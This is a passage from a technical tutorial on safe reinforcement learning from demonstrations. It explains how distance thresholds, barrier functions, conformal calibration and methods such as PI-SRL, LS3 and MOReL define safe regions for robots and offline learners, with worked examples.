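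Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the units, but each variable's weight then depends on how much it varied in the demonstrations, which has little to do with danger. The cart's position varies along the whole track, so a one-metre difference in position adds less than 0.5 to the scaled distance, even if it is the last metre before the wall.

Another option is to give each kind of quantity its own limit, which avoids having to decide how many centimetres equal one degree. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) does this for a robot arm. Starting from each demonstrated pose, the method moves the gripper around the goal by a bounded angle, keeping its distance from the goal constant. Separately, it tilts the gripper within other bounds. It then uses further checks to select which candidate poses enter the safe set.

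A measure that uses the dynamics can be much better. In the last row of the table, a threshold of 0.875 separates the safe state from the doomed ones exactly. Partial knowledge of the dynamics also helps. If the designer knows that stopping distance grows with the square of speed, they can describe the cart by $x$ and $v^2/2$ instead of $x$ and $v$. The margin then changes at the same rate everywhere, so $L$ is $\sqrt2$ at all speeds, and the threshold $m/L$ at the recorded state is 0.62, which is no smaller than it needs to be.

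Choi and colleagues use the dynamics without a full model. Their data consist of states, commands and the resulting rates of change. Under the same command, the rate of change at a new state can differ from the recorded one by at most an amount that depends on the distance between the two states. The method assumes the worst case within that range for each recording, then uses the recording that gives the best guaranteed result. From these worst-case predictions, it computes the states from which the system can still avoid a given unsafe region.

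The allowed range can come from a single constant or from a matrix with one entry for each pair of variables. The matrix is better because an entry can be zero where one variable doesn't affect another. For example, the cart's acceleration depends only on the command, and its position changes at a rate equal to its speed, so moving it 3 metres along the track doesn't change how it responds. With a zero for this effect in the matrix, a recording made at 5 metres is fully informative at 8 metres. With a single constant of 1, the same recording would have an uncertainty of 3 units there.

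In a simulation of a tiltrotor aircraft described by three variables, with sensitivities estimated from flight data, the verified region covered 51.6 percent of the true safe volume and contained no unsafe states. Each update took about 40 minutes on a graphics card, and the amount of computation grows steeply with the number of variables.

Camera images need a learned distance, because a change of lighting can alter nearly every pixel in a picture of the same scene. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the designer measures the distance between lists. But if the network was trained only on safe recordings, its training doesn't require it to distinguish a clear corridor from one blocked by a glass door. A small distance is then weak evidence of safety, and the designer should test the distance on pairs of states that look alike but differ in danger.

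### How many recordings a region needs

A small threshold is safer, but the recordings must then be closer together to cover the same region. In $n$ dimensions, covering a cube of side 1 with balls of radius θ takes at least

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{1}{V_n\,\theta^n}$$

centres, where $V_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For θ = 0.1 in two dimensions, each ball has an area of 0.0314, so a square needs at least 32. A robot arm with six joints has 12 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. There the ball's volume is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² and the cube needs at least 7.5 × 10¹¹ centres. Recording ten states a second, the arm would take about 2,400 years.

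These are lower bounds because they ignore the overlap between balls. Mulagaleti and Del Prete give a grid with spacing $2\theta/\sqrt{n}$ that is certain to cover the cube. It uses 64 points in the square and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ in the 12-dimensional cube.

The recordings don't need to cover the whole cube, though. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that demonstrations concentrate in the much smaller part of the space where useful behaviour happens. A demonstrator who always follows roughly the same route produces a thin tube that a modest number of recordings can cover, but this leaves the learning program little room to find a better route. Leaving variables out of the distance also reduces the number of recordings needed, but only variables that don't affect safety can be left out.

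The required density can also vary within a region. Mulagaleti and Del Prete check whether a set is control invariant by testing sample points, and they prove that the points can be further apart in the interior than near the boundary, where a small error can hide an exit from the set. In their two-dimensional example, with one of the settings they tried, the formula allows gaps of only about 0.004 at the boundary but around 0.2 in the deepest part. Uniform sampling took between 2.06 and 2.79 million points, depending on the setting. Varying the density cut this to between about 112,000 and 274,000, which is still a lot for a system with two variables.

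### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

A threshold below $m/L$ keeps doomed states out of the set, but the cart may still be unable to stay inside it. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.39 and the demonstrator braked fully from (8 m, 1.5 m/s), stopping at 9.125 m. A cart at (8.2 m, 1.7 m/s) is inside the set. If it also brakes fully, which is the safest action available, it stops at 9.645 m. That is 0.52 from the nearest recorded state, so the cart has left the set.

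A *control barrier function* solves this problem by including the actions. It is a function $h$ that is at least zero inside a set and negative outside. At every state, some permitted action must also satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h and the current value is 0.2, then $h$ may fall by at most 0.2 per second. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a controller that always picks such an action never leaves the set. The cart's margin is an example of a barrier function, because full braking holds the stopping point still and the margin stays constant.

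Robey and colleagues learn $h$ from recorded states and actions. They first draw balls of radius ε around the recorded states, which gives a data-defined set with θ = ε. A computer then samples points from a thin layer just outside the set, without any need for the demonstrator to go there. The program looks for a smooth function that meets three requirements:

- At recorded states well inside the set, $h$ is at least γ_safe.
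- At the sampled points in the outer layer, $h$ is at most −γ_unsafe.
- At every recorded state, the demonstrator's own action satisfies the barrier condition with γ_dyn to spare.

So far the requirements hold only at individual points. To extend them to the states in between, Robey and colleagues use the margin-over-sensitivity rule three times:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}}{L_h}, \qquad \bar\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L_h}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{dyn}}}{L_q}$$

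Here $\bar\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance from any point in the outer layer to the nearest sample. $L_h$ limits how fast $h$ changes, and $L_q$ does the same for the expression in the barrier condition. If all three inequalities hold, the learned function is a valid barrier function throughout the set, and the region where $h \ge 0$ is control invariant.

The requirements conflict because the function has to drop from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between the recorded states and the outer layer, but a steep drop makes $L_h$ large, which requires a smaller ε. Recorded states near the edge are therefore exempt from the first requirement, which makes the certified region smaller than the union of balls. In a two-dimensional test with ε = 0.0167, the balls formed a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.13 and 0.47. The certified ring ran from 0.23 to 0.40 and had roughly half the area.

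An action that moves the system firmly away from danger gives a larger γ_dyn, which allows a larger ε and so fewer samples. Robey and colleagues therefore advise the expert to demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe region. For the cart, that means recording hard braking near the wall as well as smooth cruising.

The guarantee from Robey and colleagues requires recordings, known dynamics, and balls that all lie inside a region already known to be free of collisions. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is also intractable in general, and the simplest upper bound is loose. They verified all the conditions in the two-dimensional problem. For two simulated aircraft described by six variables, they trained a neural network on an easier version of the problem. For every starting position they tried, the network kept the aircraft apart, including when the demonstrations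 came from people playing a web-based flight game.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) allows for model and measurement errors that the designer can bound, and tests the method on camera images in a driving simulator. Strong and colleagues use no model. They divide the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a sampled state at each corner, and add an error allowance that grows with the size of the triangle. The triangles therefore need to be small only where the barrier condition barely holds. The method cannot certify a set if the best the system can do from a boundary point is move to another one, and the experiments cover only two-dimensional systems.

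*Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) concerns controllers that keep a system within limits that change over time. Its guarantee from data again assumes a Lipschitz constant, and it still requires data dense enough that every point near the limits has a recorded state close to it in both time and position.

Another option is to learn a barrier function and give up the guarantee. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask ordinary users to demonstrate what they consider nearly dangerous, for example by moving an arm around a stationary robot that holds a cup of coffee. They train a neural network to give positive values to safe states and negative values to nearly dangerous ones. Nobody has to demonstrate an accident, because the robot must pass through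 the nearly dangerous states before it can do harm.

During operation, the program looks for actions that satisfy the barrier condition. Yang and colleagues explain that keeping $h$ positive on the next step is not enough, because a fast vehicle can do that until it is too close to stop. In a simulated demolition derby, with the barrier function and the policy trained one after the other, the robot succeeded in 52.3 percent of runs and got into danger in 3.3 percent. With the two trained together, it succeeded in 32.3 percent and got into danger in 77.7 percent. The results for separate training are good, but without a condition on how densely the samples cover the space, they provide little information about states far from any sample.

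### Calibrating the threshold on held-out runs

A designer with neither a margin nor a Lipschitz constant can still choose θ from data by *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that sets a threshold so that new data from the same source will fall below it with a chosen probability. If the demonstrator has made 300 runs and the designer wants at least 95 percent of new runs to stay inside the set, the steps are as follows.

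1. Set aside 99 runs at random and build the set from the other 201. Choose the distance measure, including any scaling or neural network, without using the 99.
2. For each state in a held-out run, find the distance to the nearest of the states in the 201 runs. The run's score is the largest of these distances.
3. Sort the 99 scores and set θ to the 95th smallest.

A run stays inside the set from start to finish exactly when its score is at most θ. If the same demonstrator makes one more run under the same conditions, nothing distinguishes it from the 99 held-out runs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The new run stays inside if its score is among the 95 lowest, so the probability is 95 percent, or higher if there are ties. This result requires no knowledge of the dynamics and no assumption about the shape of the data.

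For other numbers, with $n$ held-out runs and a permitted exit rate of $a$, θ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$$

With 19 held-out runs, a rate of 5 percent requires setting the threshold to the largest score. With fewer than 19, no finite threshold gives the guarantee. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, the true rate for a single θ typically differs from 95 percent by about two percentage points.

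The designer should score whole runs rather than single states. If 95 percent of states were inside the region and exits happened independently, fewer than 1 percent of 100-state runs would stay inside throughout. Real exits come in clusters, so the figure would be higher, but the designer could not tell how much higher from the per-state rate alone.

The guarantee applies to a new run by the same demonstrator under the same conditions. States inside the set may still be unsafe, because the calculation does not account for walls or brakes. If the demonstrator's runs vary a lot, θ might be 0.6, and the set would then include states near (8 m, 1.5 m/s) from which the cart hits the wall.

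The ranking argument also does not cover the policy that the program is learning, because it requires the new run to come from the same source as the held-out ones, and learning changes the policy to increase reward. If the reward is higher near the edge of the set, training moves the policy there, and its exit rate can be anything. A new driver, a heavier load or a wet floor also breaks the argument, because the new run then comes from a different source.

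Calibration is still useful because it gives a lower limit on θ, while the margin rule gives an upper one. If θ is below the calibrated value, the method penalises the demonstrator's normal variation too often, and if it is above $m/L$, the region may include doomed states. If the calibrated value is 0.6 and a rough estimate of $m/L$ is 0.4, no threshold satisfies both limits. The remedy is to record more runs, which brings the nearest neighbours closer and lowers the scores, or to change the distance measure. García and Fernández's rule, which sets θ to the average distance between successive states of the demonstrator, uses neither limit.

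### Signs of a bad threshold

The clearest sign that θ is **too small** is that the demonstrator's held-out runs leave the set more often than intended. The balls around successive recorded states may not touch. At 1.5 m/s and ten recordings a second, the cart's states are 0.15 metres apart, so with θ below 0.075 the set has gaps along the recorded path. In training, the policy is penalised almost regardless of what it does, and it either copies the demonstrator closely or stops moving.

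If the threshold is too large, training appears to go well, with few exits and rising reward, until a failure occurs with no exit before it. A designer who trains in a simulator should therefore record the time between the first exit and each failure. For example, if a cart travelling at 2 m/s needs two seconds to stop but exits only one second before it hits the wall, the exit came too late.

A large threshold can also join regions that should be separate. Suppose recorded routes pass on both sides of a pillar 0.6 metres wide, each with 0.2 metres of clearance. Once θ exceeds 0.2, the set includes part of the pillar. At 0.5, the balls from the two sides meet in the middle, and the robot can drive into the pillar without leaving the set.

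Both kinds of symptom can appear in the same training run. The corridor set described earlier excluded a fast robot that was still far from the stairs and included a slower one that could no longer stop. Raising θ to include the first robot would also include more unsafe states like the second, and lowering it to exclude the second would exclude more safe states. When this happens, the designer should change the distance measure, or give each recorded state its own radius, before adjusting θ again.

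## A nearest-neighbour safe set worked through: the PI-SRL algorithm

PI-SRL, which García and Fernández published in 2012, is a simple but complete system built on the distance rule. It stores states and actions from a demonstrator, lets the agent experiment near the stored states, and returns control to the demonstrator everywhere else. The agent is not penalised for leaving the region near the stored states, and the episode continues. The demonstrator must be available throughout training, and in the tests it is an automatic controller. García and Fernández tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter and managing a company.

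### Cases, known states and risk

A *case* has three parts: a state $s_i$, the action $a_i$ to take there, and a value $V(s_i)$, which estimates the total discounted reward from that state onwards. A new state $s$ is *known*, and the program uses the nearest stored action, if its distance $d(s)$ to the nearest case is at most θ. Otherwise it is *unknown*. The risk function expresses the same rule as a number:

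$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(s) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A risk of 1 means only that no case is close enough to supply an action, not that the state is dangerous.

To set θ, García and Fernández let the demonstrator perform the task and take the mean distance between successive states:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - s_i \rVert$$

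Suppose the cart from the wall example brakes fully from 8 metres and 1.5 m/s, and a computer records its state twice a second. The four states are (8, 1.5), (8.625, 1.0), (9, 0.5) and (9.125, 0). The distances between consecutive states are 0.80, 0.63 and 0.52, so θ, their mean, is 0.65. This is more than 0.44, the largest safe threshold at the first state. With the same brakes and wall, recording ten times a second would give a θ of about 0.13.

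The program also needs a limit on the number of cases, because a large memory slows the search for the nearest one. García and Fernández run the demonstrator several times and compare the runs step by step. If $D_i$ is the greatest distance at step $i$ between the first run and any other, the limit is

$$\eta = n + \sum_i \left\lfloor \frac{D_i}{\theta} \right\rfloor$$

For a 100-step task in which the runs differ by up to 2.5θ at every step, this gives 100 + 200 = 300 cases. When the memory is full, the program deletes the least-used cases. These may include cases for rare emergencies, but if no other case is nearby, the surrounding states become unknown again and the demonstrator takes over in them.

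| Task | State variables | θ | Case limit η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 3 | 0.01 | 207 |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 0.02 | 12,572 |
| Helicopter | 12 | 0.3 | 49,735 |
| Company | 12 | 100 | 513 |

A full helicopter episode has 6,000 steps, and the limit allows about seven extra cases per step because wind pushes each flight onto a different path. The pole task has 10,000 steps and very little noise, and its limit allows only one extra case for every four steps.

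In the parking task, the car moves at 1 m/s and each step lasts half a second, so successive positions are 0.5 metres apart and the rule should give a threshold θ of at least 0.5. The value of 0.01 implies that the program rescaled the states, but the paper doesn't explain how, so a reader can't convert θ into metres.

### Copying the demonstrator

The first stage of PI-SRL builds a copy of the demonstrator. The program starts with no cases and follows the same procedure at every step:

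1. Find the nearest case.
2. If the state is known, repeat the stored action.
3. If the state is unknown, let the demonstrator act, and store the state and action as a new case.

At first, the demonstrator chose most of the actions. After 40 to 50 trials of the parking and pole tasks, nearly every action came from stored cases, and no failures had occurred in either task.

It would be simpler to record the demonstrator and store everything. García and Fernández tried this on the helicopter, where 100 episodes gave 600,000 cases. A program that copied the nearest case crashed continuously. The PI-SRL copy, with less than a tenth as many cases, flew without crashing. Its average reward was −85,130 per episode, against −78,036 for the demonstrator. (The rewards are negative because they measure how far the helicopter strays from its target.)

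The reason is that copying errors build up. The nearest stored state is never exactly the current one, so the copied action is slightly wrong and moves the helicopter slightly off the recorded path. At the next step the nearest case is a little further away and its action fits less well. An error of 1 millimetre that grew by 2 percent per step would reach 20 metres after 500 steps, with most of the episode still to come. The simulator counts a crash at that distance from the target. The 600,000 cases contain little about how to return from positions far off the path, because the demonstrator rarely got into them.

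In the copying stage of PI-SRL, the copy makes these errors while the demonstrator is still available. When the copy drifts more than θ from every stored case, the demonstrator takes over and the program stores the correction, which adds cases where the copy lacks them. The program stores nothing in states within θ of a stored case, so its memory doesn't fill with thousands of nearly identical cases.

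Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a general result that helps explain the crashes. If a system can be unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow, then in the worst case copying errors grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for every method that learns only from recordings. They also prove that plain copying can work if the demonstrations are spread out enough and the demonstrator steadies the system.

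The other three tasks fit this explanation fairly well. In pole balancing, where the pole falls unless the controller keeps correcting it, the program that stored everything usually failed. Its average reward was 8,055, compared with 9,230 for the PI-SRL copy and 9,292 for the demonstrator. Storing everything worked about as well as PI-SRL in the parking task, where a slow car with a slightly wrong heading drifts off course only gradually. The two were also close in the company simulation, with average profits of 3.98 million euros for storing everything and 4.02 million for PI-SRL.

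*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method that also collects the expert's actions in states the learner reaches. It worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. The demonstrator takes control in PI-SRL, but in DAgger the learner usually keeps control while the expert supplies the correct action for later training, so the learner can still crash.

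### Exploring with noise

The copy is at best about as good as the demonstrator, so PI-SRL has a second stage that looks for improvements. The agent first runs the copy and sets the value of each case to the average discounted reward that followed it. It then explores by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action in known states. In an unknown state, the demonstrator acts as the backup policy until the agent is back in a known one.

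After each episode, the program updates its cases only if the total reward was within 5 percent of the best so far. For each known state in such an episode, it computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the noisy action and $s'$ is the next state. If δ is positive, the noisy action replaces the stored one and the value of the case rises by a fraction of δ. For example, suppose a case has a value of −20, and a noisy action earns −1 and leads to a state with a value of −18. Without discounting, δ is −1 − 18 + 20 = 1, so the program keeps the new action. Unknown states from a good episode become new cases with the demonstrator's actions, which is how the known region grows.

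García and Fernández describe this update as risk-seeking, because only better-than-expected results change a stored action. Suppose a tighter turn saves two steps but hits the obstacle one time in ten. Any of the nine successful episodes can add the turn to the cases, while the program discards the episode with the collision. Discarding poor episodes keeps them from spoiling the cases, but it also removes evidence of rare failures.

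In the parking task, none of the 500 trials failed with σ at 9 × 10⁻⁴, but the reward improved only slightly. With σ at 9 × 10⁻², the total reward peaked at 3,053, and there were 78.8 collisions on average, or about one for every six trials. Ten times as much noise caused more collisions and lowered the reward.

The result without collisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the car was hardly exploring. The steering command ranges from −1 to 1, and the simulation already adds noise to it with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the car's equations of motion, an error of 0.1 near straight ahead changes the heading by about 1.1 degrees per step, while exploration noise of 9 × 10⁻⁴ changes it by 0.01 degrees. Exploration noise of 9 × 10⁻² is nearly as large as the built-in noise, and it produces both a clear improvement and the collisions.

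Whether the improvement was worthwhile depends on how bad a collision is. The demonstrator averages 4.75 per trial, or 2,375 over 500 trials. The best setting scored 678 more than that, a gain of 8.6 per collision. The reward function subtracts only 1 for hitting a wall or the obstacle. If it subtracted 10, the demonstrator would have scored higher than the trained policy.

The helicopter results are more encouraging. The table gives the average reward per episode over 5,000 episodes, with ten runs of each setting.

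| Method | Reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −78,000 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9 × 10⁻⁴ | −36,000 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9 × 10⁻³ | −15,100 | a few |
| Winner of a 2009 helicopter competition | −14,300 | many more |

With the smaller σ, PI-SRL had less than half the demonstrator's loss and never crashed. The competition winner, which evolved neural networks from several starting controllers, earned slightly more reward than PI-SRL did at its best setting but crashed much more often.

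The number of failures also depends on where the best rewards are. In pole balancing, the reward is highest with the pole upright and the cart in the centre, so learning moves the known region away from the limits. In training runs with σ at 9 × 10⁻⁵, the failure rate more than halved, from 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials to 117 in the next 8,000. In parking, the shortest routes pass close to the obstacle, but the demonstrator took a long way round above it. By trial 50 the agent had found a shorter path closer to the obstacle, and by trial 100 a still shorter one below it. By trial 200 the program had deleted the cases from the original route.

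García and Fernández suggest starting with σ at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage becomes too high. This is reasonable in a simulator, but the operator of a real helicopter might find the limit only by crashing it.

### Where the assumptions fail

In another parking experiment, García and Fernández removed exploration by setting σ to 0 but raised the steering noise from 0.1 to 0.3. The car then collided repeatedly, even with the same cases that had produced no collisions before. The extra noise pushed it out of the known region, and the demonstrator could not always bring it back. With still more noise, every episode ended in a collision. σ therefore controls only the risk that the program adds by exploring. The cases also depend on the conditions in which the program collected them, so a worn steering joint could have the same effect as the added noise.

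PI-SRL assumes that nearby states need similar actions. This assumption fails when a car is heading straight for the middle of an obstacle, where a difference of a few centimetres determines whether it should turn left or right. The parking task includes such an obstacle, and PI-SRL handled it. Copying the action from a single case probably helps, because averaging a left turn and a right turn would steer the car into the obstacle. But noise can still push the car back and forth across the line between the two groups of cases, so that its turns partly cancel out.

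The algorithm also assumes that similar actions have similar effects. The car's equations satisfy this while it is moving freely, since a small change in steering causes a small change in heading. At the corner of an obstacle, however, the same small change can determine whether the car passes the obstacle or hits it.

García and Fernández assume that the copy stays among known, harmless states, but this does not follow from the rule for θ. The copy's successful flights test only the paths it takes, not the whole ball around each case. The assumption also concerns the stored actions, and exploration changes those actions in exactly the states that the program treats as safe. They acknowledge that failures are unavoidable where the known region borders directly on failure states, and suggest adding a check for known states that can lead straight to failure.

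Another helicopter test started the exploration stage from worse cases. With a copy that crashed occasionally, PI-SRL still learned a nearly optimal policy, but with more crashes during learning. With a copy that crashed in almost every episode, PI-SRL improved somewhat before levelling off.

### What later methods kept and replaced

A risk function that jumps from 0 to 1 can bring in the demonstrator too late. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter that is already about to crash when it enters an unknown state. Their newer algorithm, PR-SRL, keeps the cases, the rule for θ, the Gaussian noise and both smoothness assumptions. But it replaces the jump with a gradual curve, so that at distance $d$ from the nearest case the demonstrator acts with probability

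$$\varrho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(k(d/\theta - 1) + 1\right)}}$$

With $k$ = 6, the probability is 12 percent at half the threshold and 73 percent at the threshold itself. A larger $k$ makes the curve steeper and closer to the old rule. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign that would shift the curve the wrong way, so this version follows the paper's description.)

PR-SRL also drops the copying stage and starts with no cases, so the demonstrator does all the flying at first. Skipping that stage in PI-SRL made little difference to the final reward or the number of failures. In ten runs of 5,000 helicopter episodes with σ at 9 × 10⁻³, PR-SRL with $k$ = 6 had no crashes and earned about as much reward as PI-SRL. With $k$ = 12, it did crash. The lack of crashes with $k$ = 6 in this simulator doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent still has a 27 percent chance of choosing its own action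 at the threshold.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the margin-over-sensitivity rule instead of a fixed θ, so each safe state has its own radius, based on a cautious estimate of its margin. If the starting set is safe and the Lipschitz constant is correct, every state the agent visits is safe with high probability.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) keeps the cautious policy as a backup but doesn't use distance to decide when to switch to it. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the system that also estimates its own uncertainty. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, the backup policy acts instead. The check covers the proposed action as well as the state, so it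 can prevent a dangerous action in a familiar state. SOOPER also replaces random exploration noise with a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within its cost budget throughout training with high probability. The proof requires known Lipschitz constants, reliable uncertainty estimates and a safe backup policy. The budget limits average cost and does not rule out single failures. They tested the algorithm on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it earned about twice the reward of the original policy and met the safety constraint throughout.

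Stored demonstrations are still used to detect robot failures. FIDeL, the method in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), keeps encoded demonstrations in memory and scores new observations against them. It sets the threshold by conformal calibration instead of step length. A vision-language model then filters out harmless differences, such as a change in the background, which PI-SRL would treat as unknown. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses scores from successful runs to calibrate a threshold that changes during the task. This limits the false-alarm rate but does not guarantee that the detector catches every failure.

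## Boundaries learned with density estimates and classifiers

The distance rule works best when a few comparable numbers describe the state. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and a patient record mixes blood oxygen, age and drug doses, so a simple distance measures similarity between such states poorly. For such data, designers replace the distance with a learned score. A *density estimate* gives a high score to states that are common in the recordings. A *classifier* estimates the probability that a state belongs to a chosen group, such as the states of successful runs. The designer still has to choose a cutoff score for the data-defined set, which replaces θ.

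### From distance to density

A *kernel density estimate* puts a small bump over each of the $N$ recorded states and adds the bumps up:

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1}{N h^n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{s-s_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump, $h$ its width and $n$ the number of variables. The simplest bump, the "tophat", has a constant height within radius $h$ and is zero beyond it. The density is positive exactly where at least one recording lies within $h$, which is the distance rule with θ = $h$. A higher density threshold requires several recordings within $h$, so one odd recording no longer adds the area around it to the set. Statisticians call this a *one-class* method because it needs only one kind of example, here the safe ones.

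Like a distance threshold, a density threshold gives results that depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a demonstrator's recorded speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 2 m/s. Their density is 0.5 throughout, so a threshold of 0.4 accepts them all. If the designer describes the same motion by $v^2/2$, the density becomes $0.5/v$, and the same threshold rejects every speed above 1.25 m/s.

Long vectors cause a different problem. If 32 independent variables each follow a standard normal distribution, a typical recording lies about √32 ≈ 5.7 units from the average state, but the density at the average state is about $e^{16}$, or nine million, times higher. Any density threshold that accepts typical recordings therefore also accepts the average state, although almost no recording is near it.

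SAVED, a robot-learning algorithm from 2020, used the tophat version. It collected the states of successful runs, learned a model of the robot's dynamics, and planned actions that led back to those states. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) write in *LS3* that this approach does not extend to images because it works poorly with high-dimensional observations and because the time needed to check one state grows with the number of stored states. The LS3 planner checks about 100,000 predicted states before each action, so in the paper's largest task, with up to 75,000 demonstrated states, the tophat rule would need up to 7.5 billion distance calculations per action.

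### A classifier for camera images: LS3

LS3 first compresses each image into 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses the image and the other tries to rebuild it. The 32 numbers keep whatever helps most with rebuilding the image, which may not include what matters for safety. An obstacle that covers 9 of the 4,096 pixels takes up only about 0.2 percent of the image, so leaving it out of the 32 numbers can make the rebuilt image only slightly less accurate.

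A second network, the classifier $f$, then estimates the probability that an encoded state belongs to a successful run. Its negative examples come from unsuccessful runs. This makes some labels misleading, because a run can pass through perfectly good states before it fails. LS3 corrects for this by passing safety backwards along each run. The training target for a state is

$$y(s_t) = \max\big\{\mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ is in a successful run}],\; \gamma_S\, f(s_{t+1})\big\}$$

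where $\gamma_S$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a failed run crosses a state that the classifier scores at 1. With $\gamma_S$ = 0.9, the state just before the crossing gets a target of 0.9 instead of 0, and the one before that gets 0.81. With a threshold of 0.8, both are inside the set, while a state three steps before the crossing gets 0.73 and is outside.

The reasoning is sound if repeating the action would lead to the crossing again, since one good action is enough to make a state recoverable. If chance affects the outcome, a lucky step can cause a dangerous state to be added to the set.

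The planner samples action sequences of three to five steps and predicts their results with a learned model of the dynamics. The predicted end state must lie in the safe set, but the states before it may be outside. A separate classifier, trained on examples of violations, estimates whether any state on the way breaks a constraint. LS3 carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again, so it can explore a few steps beyond its past successes as long as the plan is predicted to end in the safe set. In tests on the block-pushing task, longer plans strayed too far, and LS3 soon stopped improving with one-step plans.

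In most tasks the threshold starts at 0.8. When no plan meets it, LS3 multiplies it by 0.8 and searches again, so repeated failures lower it to 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. At 0.41 the planner can accept end states that, by the classifier's estimate, are more likely to be outside the set than inside. This rule keeps the robot moving, but it loosens the boundary when the robot has no familiar way back. A backup policy would be more cautious in those situations.

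Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks: steering a point around an obstacle, moving a two-joint arm around a forbidden zone, and pushing three blocks without knocking them off a table. The results table gives the percentages of training runs that succeeded and that broke a constraint, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Task | LS3: success / violation | LS3 without the safe set: success / violation |
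|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8 / 0.5 | 81.8 / 1.9 |
| Reaching | 87.0 / 10.2 | 73.6 / 24.7 |
| Pushing | 64.8 / 10.7 | 36.6 / 12.2 |

The safe set raised the success rate in every task and clearly reduced violations in two of them. In the pushing task, the difference in violations is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

The other baselines were AWAC, which learns from recorded data before it practises, and SACfD, a version of the SAC algorithm that starts from demonstrations and is penalised for violations. A third added a learned recovery policy to SACfD. None of them matched LS3's success rates, but SACfD broke constraints in only 3.3 percent of runs on the pushing task. Wilcox and colleagues explain that it succeeded less often and so spent less time near the danger. This can only be part of the reason, because SACfD succeeded in 42.5 percent of runs, which makes about 8 violations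 for every 100 successes, compared with about 17 for LS3.

In another test, LS3 controlled a real surgical robot that had to guide a cable around an obstacle. LS3 soon reached the goal faster than the demonstrator. SACfD did not learn the task with or without the recovery policy, and it broke the constraint more often than LS3.

LS3 needs other data besides safe trajectories. The navigation task used 50 successful demonstrations and 50 runs with deliberate violations, and the pushing task used 500 successes and 300 random or violating runs. The set also reflects confidence in finishing the task, so a robot standing safely in a corner that no successful run visited is outside it. New failures near old successes can shrink the set during training. Raising the threshold restrained exploration at first, but when it was too high, the planner began to choose states with inflated classifier scores.

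### Stopping where the models disagree: MOReL

A hospital cannot let a program experiment with treatments on patients, but *offline* reinforcement learning can train a policy entirely on existing records. A common approach is to learn a model of the dynamics from the records and train the policy in that model. The model is unreliable where there are few records, and training for high rewards tends to lead the policy to situations where the model predicts better outcomes than would really occur.

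*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) puts a boundary inside the learned model. It calls a state-action pair known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance α of the truth, and unknown otherwise. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any event. An unknown pair sends the simulated agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, the discounted total is −100.

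Checking the guarantee requires knowing the true dynamics, so the practical version trains several models on the same data and compares their predictions. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a state-action pair as unknown if the largest difference between any two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 metres and three models of a cart predict that its next position will be 8.10, 8.11 and 8.12 metres. The largest difference is 0.02 metres, so the pair is known. At a speed missing from the data, the models might predict 7.9, 8.1 and 8.4 metres. The largest difference is then 0.5 metres, so the pair is unknown and the simulated cart halts.

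Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model is approximately a lower limit on its real value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the real value can be lower than the model's by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

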